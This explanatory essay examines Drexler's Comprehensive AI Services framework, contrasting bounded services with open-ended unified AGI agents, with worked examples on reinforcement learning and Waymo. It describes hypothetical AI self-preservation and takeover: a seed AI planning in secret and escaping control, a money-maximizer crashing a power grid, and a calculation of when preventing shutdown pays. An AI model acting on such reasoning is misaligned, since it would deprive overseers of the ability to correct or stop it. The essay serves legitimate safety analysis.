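# Bounded AI services and open-ended unified agents in Eric Drexler's services framework

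## What is the services framework, and what was it arguing against?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how people might build and use very capable artificial intelligence. K. Eric Drexler developed it at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He defines a service as a task, such as translating a letter or steering a car, that an AI system performs for a person or another program. CAIS treats general intelligence as a property of a large pool of services, including one that develops new services. The rival model is the unified agent, a single system that has general capabilities and uses them to pursue its own goals in the world. Drexler calls it an "AGI agent", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

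*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) states the model in full. The institute published it as a technical report that January, in forty numbered sections. Drexler wrote these as separate Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. The sections overlap, and he warns in the preface that his framing of basic concepts shifted over the period and that he did little to make the terminology consistent. "Agent", for example, refers to a self-driving car in one section and a potential threat to humanity in another. In an earlier London conference talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) traced some of the thinking to conversations around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee.

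Drexler wrote the report because people who studied the risks of advanced AI mostly reasoned about powerful agents, while the AI that laboratories were producing looked to him like a growing collection of capabilities in which agency was optional. The report came out a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model, so its examples are mostly game-playing programs, translation systems and self-driving cars.

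### The self-improving machine

The picture that Drexler opposed goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also recognized that the machine might not be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it ...", a phrase Drexler quotes.

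Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked across the hall from Drexler in Oxford, gave this worry its modern form. Much work in this tradition models the machine as a rational agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an agent values catching a train at 10 and missing it at 0, and counts a taxi fare as a loss of 2. A taxi that arrives in time with probability 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and a free walk that succeeds with probability 0.6 is worth 6, so the agent takes the taxi. Such an agent becomes worrying when its utility function scores future states of the whole world, because then almost anything that happens anywhere can count for or against its plan. Having a utility function is not alarming in itself. As Drexler points out, even a system that never acts satisfies the formal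 conditions for having one.

Two theses explain why Bostrom thought such an agent dangerous. The first, which Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have no purpose except to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so more of it would make the machine better at calculating digits without giving it a reason to care about anything else.

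The second thesis concerns instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve some further goal. In an example from Minsky that Drexler repeats, a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. According to Bostrom, a few subgoals of this kind would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, protection of the agent's present goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The pi machine would have a use for unlimited matter and energy, and a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off.

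Together, the intelligence explosion and the two theses lead to a takeover scenario. *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, divides this scenario into phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. At some point the system becomes the main source of its own improvement and acquires whatever abilities it still lacked. It then works out a long-term plan in secret while behaving well, escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it carries out the plan openly.

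In this story one system does the research, has the abilities that the research produces, and decides how to use them. Good's argument requires only that machines become good at designing machines. Drexler objects that many people also assumed a particular system would transform itself and act in the world as an agent, though nobody had shown this to be necessary.

### From automated research to comprehensive services

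Drexler's alternative begins with the question of where AI systems come from. They come from research and development, and research and development breaks down into tasks. The argument can then run as follows:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research and development.
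4. Creating a new AI service is a piece of AI research and development.
5. So automated development can produce a service for any new task that a client brings.
6. A pool of services with that ability is general, whether or not any member of it is.

The first three lines follow a short deduction near the start of Drexler's report, and the others draw on his later sections. The argument depends mostly on line 1, which Drexler offers as a hypothesis. Nothing here defends it against someone who doubts that AI will ever automate everything people do. But that person also has little reason to expect Good's machine, which would surpass people at every intellectual activity. The opponents Drexler had in mind did expect such a machine, so they already shared the premise.

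In lines 2 and 3, the argument relies on the claim that AI research can be done in pieces. Drexler's examples include inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs, and designing chips. These pieces depend on one another only loosely, and none requires a system that can do everything.

By 2017 there were already working examples, and several of them used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a system's behaviour so that it earns higher scores, called rewards. When a program learns an Atari video game, for example, the reward is the points it scores, and the training algorithm makes the moves that led to more points more likely. The resulting rule for choosing a joystick move based on what is on the screen is called a policy, and one game from start to finish is called an episode. Researchers had used the same method to design neural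 networks, where the choices concern the parts of a network and the reward depends on how well the finished network performs. In his talk, Drexler described such systems as outperforming human designers at this one job. He also recalled a senior person at the AI laboratory DeepMind telling him that choosing training settings, another laborious step, would always need human judgement, but a DeepMind paper then showed a program doing it better than people.

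These were narrow successes. People still had to decide what range of designs the program would search, and Drexler expected the field to depend on that kind of human insight for some time. He argued that even partial automation speeds up the testing and use of each human idea, which speeds up further automation.

To illustrate lines 4 and 5, suppose a shipping company wants software that can read damaged labels. One service discusses the company's needs with its staff and asks about whatever is unclear. Another proposes a design, and others build and test it. Once the label reader is in use, still others monitor its mistakes and prepare the next version. The label reader contains none of these services and does not change between versions. It is a product of AI development, as a car is a product of a factory. Drexler says that other development services develop the development services themselves,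 in a regress he calls "loopy, not infinite".

Drexler told his London audience that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI, and that he avoided the older term because people who hear "AGI" think of an agent. His model is comparable to a large city, where residents can get almost anything made, including things that nobody there has made before, even though no single tradesman can do everything. Drexler describes the general capacity in his model as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality".

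Drexler's framework still allows for an intelligence explosion. He thinks that automated research could accelerate without obvious limit, and that this is the most direct route to very rapid progress, since putting the whole research process into one autonomous system would only make the engineering harder. The improvement happens across a body of technology, where people can inspect the parts and test each product before they release it. The deduction shows that a general pool of services is possible if a general machine is, but it doesn't establish whether developers would keep the parts separate.

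### Translation as the model case

Drexler uses the example of machine translation to answer the natural objection that a system clever enough to be useful at a hard task would need to know so much about the world that it would amount to a unified agent anyway.

A translation system takes text in one language and returns text in another. The task is bounded, meaning that its scope, duration and budget are limited and that nothing after the translation is finished counts towards success. But there is no limit to the knowledge that can help with it. A chemistry textbook is easier to translate for someone who knows chemistry, and a novel for someone who understands human motives. Drexler adds history, philosophy, geophysics and engineering, and expects strong incentives to build all this knowledge into translation systems. This had already begun when he wrote. Google's translation system had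 learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a single version with 278 million adjustable parameters could handle twelve language pairs almost as well as the best systems built for one pair each. Researchers who examined its internal workings found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns in different languages, which suggests that the system had come to represent meaning as well as vocabulary.

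Through all of this, Google's system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and Drexler argues that a vastly more knowledgeable successor need not have one either. He draws on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, then a very high level can serve the goal of translating one page. He thinks training that rewards both quality and efficiency would push the system to use its computation only on that page. In Drexler's talk, the translator is the standard example of a superintelligent system that is not an agent.

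Translation requires broad knowledge but no action in the world beyond producing text, so it refutes the idea that broad knowledge must bring broad goals. This one case doesn't show that most valuable work is like translation. Drexler expected many other tasks to fit the same pattern, from driving cars to planning a city's transport, but he called the full range of such tasks an open question.

### Description, advice and the claim about value

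The fourth section of Drexler's report presents CAIS as both a forecast of how AI will develop and a recommendation for developing it safely. As a description, CAIS holds that AI already reaches people as services that translate, steer vehicles, recognise faces and beat Go masters, and that this pattern can continue without a break to superhuman levels. As a prescription, it advises developers to keep to the pattern deliberately, because they can then have systems compete with and criticise one another, avoiding the classic dangers of a single self-modifying agent. Drexler considers it fortunate that the forecast and the recommendation coincide, since developers will more readily adopt a safety strategy that does not slow them down.

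If laboratories built unified agents, that would count against the forecast, but the advice might be as good as ever. Drexler himself allowed for this possibility, writing that so many people want to realise the dream of AGI that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it.

That makes incentives important, and Drexler addresses them in his twelfth section. He considers two reasons to think unified agents are nearly unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI may produce them more or less by itself, which he answers with the argument from automated research. The second is that they would be so valuable that developers could hardly resist building them. He answers this with the section's title, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". The claim is about what a unified agent would add for its user beyond what the available services already provide, and Drexler counts agents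 that perform bounded tasks among those services.

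## Which agents does the framework accept?

Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products" in the abstract of his report. On this view, a developer makes an agent, like a translation program, because a client wants something done. He expects demand for agents, writing that "people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world", and he counts the development of "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the services in a comprehensive pool. The framework also includes agents that are both general and intelligent, which he calls "surely useful".

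Whether the framework accepts an agent depends mostly on whether it is "stable" and "task-oriented". An agent is task-oriented if a client sets its task and its work ends when the task does. It is stable if it does not rewrite itself in use and changes only when developers release a new version. Neither requirement limits an agent's ability, and Drexler thinks a stable agent could perform at a superintelligent level.

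Many of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning (RL), and the success of that method had raised doubts about the framework. Drexler thinks outsiders conflate several things that AI developers routinely separate, starting with learning and competence, when they picture RL as producing an agent that acts, collects rewards and comes to want more of them.

### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, he would learn nothing more from his work, but he could still solve hard problems, and people would still call him intelligent. This separation between learning and ability is rare in people but standard in AI, where a developer trains a system, fixes its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and releases copies that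 do not learn.

Drexler complains that the usual definitions of superintelligence, from Good's to Bostrom's, describe competence and leave readers to assume that learning comes with it. This assumption matters for safety because if every capable system had to keep learning as it worked, any of them might change into something its developers had never tested. A released version that stays fixed does not have this problem, however capable it is.

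### Three levels of reinforcement learning

Drexler separates three levels in reinforcement learning (RL). Developers choose a task, write the rule that assigns rewards, and build an RL system. The RL system runs copies of a policy, often many at once, records what happens and adjusts the policy. The trained policy then performs the task. Each level has a different measure of success. Developers keep or drop a training algorithm based on its results and promise. The RL system assigns rewards but doesn't receive them, so the episodes it runs are simply resources used to produce a better policy.

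A little mathematics shows where reward enters. At each step *t* of an episode, the policy takes in an observation *o* and gives a probability for each possible action *a*, written π(*a* | *o*). The reward rule then assigns that step a number *r*. The return over an episode of *T* steps is the sum

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many algorithms also shrink later rewards slightly, so that earlier ones count for more. After the episode, one of the simplest training algorithms changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

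θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ [log π(a₁ | o₁) + … + log π(a_T | o_T)]

Here *b* is the average return over recent episodes, α is a small step size, and the term beginning with ∇ is the direction of change that would make the episode's actions more probable. The update therefore makes those actions more likely if the episode's return was above average and less likely if it was below.

The return *G* appears in the update but not in π. The policy's inputs in this standard arrangement are observations, and once training ends, developers can stop computing rewards without changing the policy's behaviour. This is why Drexler says that reward shapes behaviour during training but is not something the trained policy seeks. He adds that modern RL systems pool the experience of many copies and may have some copies take actions that lower their own rewards to improve training, which would be strange if the copies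 were reward-seekers.

The argument counts against the idea that RL must produce an agent that values reward for its own sake, but it leaves open what a trained policy aims at, if anything. Training favours whatever earned high returns, and a policy might have earned them by pursuing an aim of its own that happened to coincide with the reward.

### One car trip

A self-driving car illustrates all three levels. On a ride to the airport, the episode starts when the car pulls away and ends at the drop-off. In training, the developers give 50 points for arriving and subtract 1 for each minute, 5 for each hard brake and 1,000 for a collision. A 20-minute trip with one hard brake scores 50 − 20 − 5 = 25, and a gentler 24-minute trip with no hard brakes scores 50 − 24 = 26. If these two trips were the whole sample, the average would be 25.5, and the update would make the gentler driving a little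 more likely and the brisker driving a little less likely.

The sum excludes everything after the drop-off. The policy gets no reward for the car's later trips or for staying in service next year, which is one reason to hope that a bounded task gives it no use for power or survival beyond the trip. But the return is still 26 if the car lets its passenger out and then blocks a bus lane. Harm that falls outside the sum, or that the reward rule fails to measure, has no effect on training until the developers notice it and change the rule.

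The policy is frozen on the real trip. If the car handles an unfamiliar arrangement of traffic cones badly, its parameters are still unchanged when it reaches the airport, so the car has learned nothing. But it has made a recording, which the company pools with others from the fleet. Engineers use the pool to train a new version, test it centrally, and send it to every car.

Drexler uses simple arithmetic to explain why learning as a fleet works better for cars than learning alone. A fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/*N*. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the fleet makes that error about once, and any particular car has at most a 1/*N* chance of making it. The fleet also needs less human advice per car. Supervising a single car that needed help with every unfamiliar situation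 might be intolerable, but in a large fleet a person has to deal with each common situation only when it first comes up.

### Waymo in 2026

The robotaxi company Waymo now runs a service much like this. Its post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, with reinforcement learning during training and a separate safety check while the car is on the road. In *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of that post, Gravell matches the three parts to the policy, its environment and its reward.

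The simulator has to react to the policy. Waymo (2026) explains that in a plain replay of recorded traffic, the other vehicles carry on regardless of what the Driver does, so the Driver cannot learn from the effects of its actions. In a "closed-loop" simulation, the surrounding traffic responds when the Driver brakes or swerves. Waymo (2026) wrote in its announcement of a new simulator that the Driver covers billions of miles in virtual worlds, where it can practise situations long before it meets them on public roads. According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo also applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update.

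Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its robotaxis had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In the same article, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautioned that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. In terms of the three levels, the figures average over a long series of policies, and the current policy drove only some of those miles.

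Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and gradually brought them back from late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers an earlier recall over cars that drove past ramp-closure signs.

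Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported two more recalls in November, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected with new software before filing the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury. At the end of November, its only remedy was keeping the cars off freeways.

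A car with no goals beyond its trip can still drive passengers through a place where people are repairing the road. Developers fixed the hand-signal fault much as Drexler would expect, with one central correction for thousands of cars. The closed-lane errors are harder to reconcile with his 1/*N* bound, which holds only if developers correct each new error promptly. The same kind of error happened eleven times in under six weeks, after an earlier round of corrections. Pooled experience can help a company notice a problem quickly, but engineers still have to find the solution. Waymo could narrow the task immediately, though, because it decides which roads a trip may use.

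Waymo is also relevant to a narrower dispute about "end-to-end" training, in which a single network learns everything from raw input to final action. Researchers had asked Drexler whether this would lead to opaque systems that do everything. He accepts the method for particular tasks but doubts that it is the best way to build general ability, because it is hard to see what reward would train a single system both to drive and to make witty conversation. He expects broad systems to draw on components that have learned narrower subjects in depth. A model trained only on roads, for example, may not anticipate a child running after a ball, which is rare on roads and common on playgrounds.

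Waymo's history only partly fits this. It began with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, but gradually moved away from that design, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The company now builds on one large model with a few major parts, a less divided design than Drexler expected. But it told Axios that its competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, and it has kept the separate safety check.

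### Game-playing agents

Games are even more clearly bounded episodes than car trips, because the rules determine when a game ends. A Go program wins or loses, and the next game starts from an empty board.

Drexler uses video games as evidence that reward differs from utility. When DeepMind trained agents to play several Atari games, the scores had no common scale, so researchers could not simply add them up to measure how well things were going for the agent. They had to keep adjusting the rewards so that each game gave a useful training signal at each stage. Rewards that engineers rescale whenever it helps training are poor candidates for what an agent ultimately values.

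### Why curiosity in training is acceptable

Driving and Go have fairly clear measures of success. Many other human tasks are less clearly defined, and learning them may take exploration without a specific goal. Drexler expects researchers to keep training systems through such exploration because human-like skills are valuable, human-like experience may be necessary for general learning ability, and the field has aimed to match human abilities since Alan Turing.

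A program rewarded only for leaving a large maze may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, and until then the training algorithm has nothing to work with. Developers can add curiosity, in the technical sense of a bonus for novelty, given for instance whenever the program wrongly predicts what it will see next. The program then explores and eventually finds the exit. Other systems learn by imitating people in videos, or build a model of their surroundings and try out plans in it before acting, which researchers call imagination.

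Drexler accepts all of this because he thinks skills can be separated from goals. A system could learn an unlimited number of bounded tasks through curiosity and imitation without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. He attributes the contrary intuition to biology, where the same animal learns and acts and has to survive throughout. Even if open-ended training did produce an opaque agent with troubling goals, he argues, developers could use it as a source of skills for smaller systems that lack the information and goals that made the original dangerous. He notes that refining a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it from experience.

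The fallback requires developers to separate the skill from the goal, but Drexler doesn't show how they would check that they had. Removing the novelty bonus at the end of training also doesn't remove the habits it produced, so a policy that learned to explore may well keep exploring. Drexler is clearer about what people might do with human-like skills. His example is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained, among other things, to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and to keep conversations going as long as possible, which by his account it did very well.

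### Shah's objection: learning and planning at run time

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had read drafts of the report and discussed them with Drexler, thought its account of RL missed the usual worry. That worry is mostly about a policy that learns or plans while it is running. Shah said this could happen if developers let the training algorithm continue during use, if they trained a policy to be good at learning, or if an ordinary policy used an external memory to carry out a planning process separate from the training algorithm.

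A policy can learn even when its parameters are frozen. For example, a policy that faces two slot machines might follow a fixed rule of trying each machine ten times, writing down the payouts, and then playing the better one. Its parameters never change, but it plays better in the second hour than in the first because it has recorded which machine paid more. Drexler cites research from 2016 in which RL produced systems of this general kind. Researchers trained networks on many related problems until the networks could improve at a new one using only their internal memory. He mentions the work to show that RL has products other than agents, and does not discuss what it means for the separation of learning from competence.

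Drexler's framework has always allowed planning at run time. Go programs look many moves ahead while they play, and Drexler sketches a large fleet whose agents "independently plan, act, and adapt". So his separation of learning from competence can't be the whole answer to Shah, and the rest has to come from other parts of the report.

The strongest reply concerns training that continues in use. Drexler argues that a vehicle that learned only from its own experience could not compete with a fleet that pooled its vehicles' experience, so developers have a commercial reason to centralise learning. This is persuasive for robotaxis, which all do much the same job, but less so for an assistant whose value lies in knowing one client. Language-model agents with memory have since made such assistants common.

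Drexler's report says that developers can control what a system remembers by restarting it from a saved state. If someone wipes the slot-machine player's notes every evening, it has to start over each morning. This works as long as the developers are willing to lose whatever was useful in the notes.

Drexler expects the same pressure for efficiency as in translation to weed out planning that does not help with the task. But that pressure would not remove planning that does help, and a long, complicated task may need a lot of it. Shah described a concrete and, he thought, somewhat plausible danger in which developers run powerful RL in a very complex environment and training produces a long-term planner because only a long-term planner does well there.

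Two years later, Shah pressed the objection harder, arguing that even if a system must learn about a subject before it can act competently in it, developers might not notice the learning. A system could plan to take over the world, read genetics textbooks if the plan called for a pandemic, and wait until it was confident of success, without first making failed attempts that everyone could see. Shah added that this could happen even with a system trained by a standard RL algorithm.

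The objection does not show that RL agents generally turn out like this. Shah also thought it reasonable to predict that future systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried that training might produce a policy with an objective of its own. But he was right that a policy's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed. If an agent has a memory and can plan, whether its design is acceptable also depends on how much it may retain and how far ahead its task rewards it for planning.

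Drexler concedes part of this when he writes that the levels he distinguishes "can be collapsed". His example is a system driven by reinforcement learning that can read and write across the internet, and whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

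## What kind of agent does the framework argue against?

Drexler clearly fears the system that moves money into chosen accounts, but it is less clear which of its features he objects to. No amount of money would complete its objective, but the example doesn't require it to rewrite its own code or to be good at anything besides making money. Drexler never defines "AGI agent" in one place. He comes closest in section 12 of his report, where he describes a "single, conceptually-opaque, self-modifying agent" that pursues, or tends to pursue, goals in the world.

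### Five properties under one name

Across the report, Drexler attributes five main properties to AGI agents:

- They have open-ended goals. In section 19 he describes these as goals "of indefinite scope and duration", and in section 14 he gives "money-maximizers" as an example.
- They persist. In section 5 he lists continuous existence among the assumptions that people carry over from living things to AI. In section 19 he adds that an agent with long-term goals has to preserve both itself and those goals.
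- They modify themselves. The agents that he calls unnecessary at the head of section 12 are "self-modifying AGI agents".
- They are opaque. According to sections 12 and 14, people outside cannot see how such an agent works or how it gains new abilities.
- They hold general capability in one system. In section 13 he complains that the usual model packs every ability into a single autonomous agent.

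A system can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a trader tells a program to make as much money as it can before the market closes, and then deletes it. The program's goal has no upper limit but lasts only an afternoon. A service set to remind someone in nine years to renew a passport has a persistent but very small goal.

Whether a system modifies itself depends partly on where an observer draws its boundary. Drexler thinks self-modification is a poor description of Waymo releasing a new version of the software in its cars, although one could treat the company and its fleet as one large system that has modified itself.

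Drexler is least concerned about opacity. He expects neural networks to remain hard to interpret, and in section 9 he warns against assuming otherwise. He cares more about whether people can see what services the components request from one another. A system that organises food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery. A request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might set off a warning, even if nobody understood how the networks worked inside. An agent that did everything within one network would make no such request for people to notice.

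### Where the danger comes from

In its entry on AI services, the online forum LessWrong contrasts a service with "agentic AGI", which pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. On this common reading, Drexler objects only to agents with open-ended, persistent goals.

This reading fits most of what Drexler says about risk. In section 19, he points out that the "wide range" of final goals in Bostrom's thesis about instrumental subgoals is still limited, and that such subgoals are worth pursuing only for goals that extend indefinitely into the future.

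Suppose a system can spend *c* hours now on acquiring extra computers, which will then save it *b* hours of work every day. Over a task that lasts *T* days, the net saving is

bT − c

With *c* = 10 and *b* = 1, a system with one day's work would lose 9 hours by acquiring the computers, and a system with a thousand days' work would gain 990. If the goal has no end date, the gain has no limit, and even an acquisition that uses a great many hours eventually saves more than it used. Here the hours saved equal the hours used after ten days, so a long bounded task gives less protection than a short one.

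Drexler worries about agents that pursue open-ended goals in the world, not about open-endedness itself. He is content for basic AI research to be "open-ended, recursive, and fast", because it produces algorithms and training methods that need not affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them.

Section 28 is compatible with the common reading that the danger comes from open-ended goals, even though it says that narrow goals can be dangerous too. In it, Drexler accepts Bostrom's case that people cannot safely give a self-improving, general-purpose agent a broad goal, or even one of the "seemingly narrow goals that might motivate catastrophic actions". But a narrow goal can still be open-ended. Minsky's chess machine had no goal except to play chess well, and more machinery would always have helped it play better. The passage therefore need not mean that the danger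 lies in the agent's ability to improve itself.

Self-modification does add its own danger, because test results may no longer apply once the agent has changed itself. This would be a problem even if all the agent's tasks were bounded, so the common reading is incomplete even as an account of the risk.

### Why Drexler thinks such an agent unnecessary

The common reading does worse with the argument about value, which Drexler makes mainly in sections 11 to 13. In outline, he reasons like this:

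1. An agent that could improve itself without limit would need a general ability to develop new AI capabilities.
2. Developers who could build that ability into an agent could instead use it directly, to develop whatever services people wanted.
3. Those services would cover everything useful that the agent could do for a client.
4. So the client would gain nothing from having the agent, and the developers would find it harder to test and control the parts.

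This is an argument against combining the means of development and its products in one system. It counts against self-modification and against giving one system every capability, but it doesn't involve the agent's goals.

Separate systems can also check one another, and Drexler points out that modeling two of them as a single agent excludes by assumption the client's freedom to consult one without the other. Users can still have a smooth experience with separate systems, because a comprehensive pool of services would include one that coordinates the rest and presents them through a single interface. From outside, the pool could look much like a well-behaved AGI agent.

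The common reading is therefore right about the main source of danger but leaves out most of the case that such agents are unnecessary. Drexler does connect value with goals in section 19, but his claim there is limited. He writes that it is hard to identify bounded human goals that anything else could serve more readily than services, and he sets aside goals that are "explicitly world-optimizing". His account of risk implies that a fixed agent with an open-ended goal is dangerous, but his argument about packaging barely applies to such an agent.

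### Unnecessary and risky, but possible

Drexler accepts that AGI agents are possible. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), his slides for a January workshop in Puerto Rico, describes the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part includes the claim that comprehensive services will likely come before AGI agents. Drexler thinks that commercial and military competition do not in themselves create a need for such agents, but that scientific curiosity and old ambitions will encourage people to build them anyway. He therefore forecasts that someone probably will unless others prevent it.

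The framework would even make an AGI agent easier to build, because a pool that can develop any service can also develop such an agent. Drexler explicitly includes "unaligned" agents, whose goals conflict with what people want. Building one could be a bounded task, in which a client orders the agent and the developers deliver it within their budget. But the limits on that job would not restrict what the agent does afterwards.

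Under the framework, developers should favour task-focused systems until researchers know how to align an agent's overall goals with human values, because such systems do not raise that problem in its general form. Drexler also wants the world to prepare for the agents that people build anyway. In section 32 he proposes using superintelligent services to design defences in advance, with one team inventing attacks and another, given far larger resources, trying to block them.

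Drexler objects to relying on AGI agents for work that services could do more safely, but he doesn't argue that no such agent should ever exist. In section 29, he writes that some AGI agents would be persons in the moral sense, and that failing to treat them as persons could do grave harm. He hopes that strong security services would allow people and such agents to live together under a shared framework of law.

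### Two accounts of a service

Drexler contrasts AGI agents with services, so his position also depends on what counts as a service. In section 3, a service is simply a task that a system performs for a client. In the conclusions to his overview, he describes services as "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", but he calls such bounds typical of services and does not require them. LessWrong's definition includes the bounds but not the client.

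The two accounts differ on a system whose owner tells it to make as much money as possible. It counts as a service under section 3 because it performs a task for a client, its owner. But it fails every bound, because no sum counts as enough, more computers and capital would always help, and the owner has set no date for it to stop. If the owner had instead asked it to sell a car by Friday for at least £4,000, spending no more than £50 on advertisements, the task would have satisfied both accounts.

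A system can also meet the bounds without having a client. For example, Bostrom's pi machine could belong to nobody and decide for itself to calculate a thousand digits on one computer before noon. Drexler says in section 3 that when a system acts on its own behalf, it makes more sense to speak of its goals than of a service.

Drexler's discussion of money-seeking systems suggests that he has the bounds in mind when he contrasts services with AGI agents. In section 14 he calls money-seeking systems agents "that pursue open-ended goals in the world", and he never says that having an owner would turn one into an ordinary service. He may have seen little need to choose between the two accounts, since he believes that essentially all practical tasks have natural limits or could be given some. If that is true, almost everything a client wants will satisfy both accounts. The owner who wants as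 much money as possible is an exception, which is awkward for the claim that agents add little value beyond services.

### Bounded or open-ended, divided or unified

It is easy to run together two questions about any AI system. Is there a point at which its task is finished? And is the work divided among separate systems that people can test and replace, or does one system do all of it? The answers can combine in four ways:

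| | Divided among separate systems | Unified in one system |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded task** | An engineering design service that works on one client's order | A single network that plays one video game |
| **Open-ended goal** | An autonomous corporation that seeks unlimited profit through many AI services | A single agent that seeks as much money as possible online |

Drexler mentions systems of all four kinds, though he does not say how an autonomous corporation would divide its work. In the design service, which he describes in some detail, one component turns the client's wishes into a rough concept, and another turns that concept into a formal specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score the results. The game player is a single end-to-end network, so nobody can separate its perception from its planning. Like the design service, though, it has a bounded task.

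The two distinctions are independent because one concerns what counts as success and the other concerns how the work is divided. If the corporation replaced its separate pricing, purchasing and advertising systems with a single network, more profit would still always count as better. If developers split the game player into a vision component and a planning component, the game would still end at the same point.

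Drexler's argument about risk mostly concerns the bottom row of the table. His argument about value applies only to systems in the right-hand column that have general capability, so he does not object to the game player. A general-purpose model that performs one bounded task at a time would belong in the same cell as the game player, but he would question the benefit of putting so much capability into one system. The money-seeking agent at the bottom right is closest to his AGI agent, and would match it if it were also general, opaque and self-modifying.

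It is easy to overlook that a corporation's work as a whole never finishes, because each of its services may have a bounded task, such as setting today's price for a product or paying an invoice by Friday. Drexler expects human organisations that use AI services to pursue Bostrom's subgoals enthusiastically, and he observes that the world economy already gathers resources and improves its technology without a central plan. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way a plant grows towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. But limiting every part of a system may not limit the whole, and Drexler also warns that services working together could start to behave like a risky agent that nobody meant to build.

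## Does a bounded task keep a capable system's behaviour bounded?

Drexler's point about instrumental subgoals suggests that a bounded task will limit the behaviour of even a very capable system, because such subgoals aren't worthwhile when the task will soon be over. In section 8 of his report, he adds that developers can train a system to avoid wasteful activity by penalising it for the resources it uses and for its unintended effects.

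Both arguments are about which behaviour would be useful given the task. Drexler says less about the separate question of whether a trained system's goals will be limited to what its task rewards.

### When gaining resources pays

A system with a deadline pays for new resources partly in lost time. Suppose it completes one unit of work per step and has *H* steps in all. It can spend the first *k* steps gaining resources, which then raise its output by a fraction *g* for the rest of the task. This pays only if

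(H − k)(1 + g) > H

which rearranges to

H > k(1 + g)/g

With *k* = 10 and *g* = 0.5, the threshold is 30 steps. On a 20-step task, the system would complete 15 units of work instead of 20. On a 100-step task, it would complete 135 instead of 100.

For short tasks, this supports Drexler. If the resources take ten steps to gain, gaining them can't help with a task of ten steps or fewer, however useful they are, because the task ends before they can be used. But *k* depends on the system's abilities. If the system can gain the same resources in one step, the threshold falls from 30 steps to 3. A person might need weeks to raise money and rent servers, while a program with a payment card and a cloud account might need seconds.

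A time limit set in hours also becomes looser as systems get faster. If one system can take 20 steps in an hour, a system that works ten times as fast can take 200. A limit tight enough for one version of a service may therefore be too loose for the next, even if the task is the same.

Developers can push the threshold back up by charging for resources. If the acquisition also costs the system *c* units of output, it pays only when

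H > (k(1 + g) + c)/g

For the system that needs one step, a charge of 20 units raises the threshold from 3 steps to 43.

Survival is a harder case for Drexler because staying switched on may take no preparation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will shut a system down before it finishes a 20-step task. If the system's only goal is to finish, preventing the shutdown is worth a tenth of the task's value. The deadline only limits how long survival is useful to the system.

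### Four limits that a task can have

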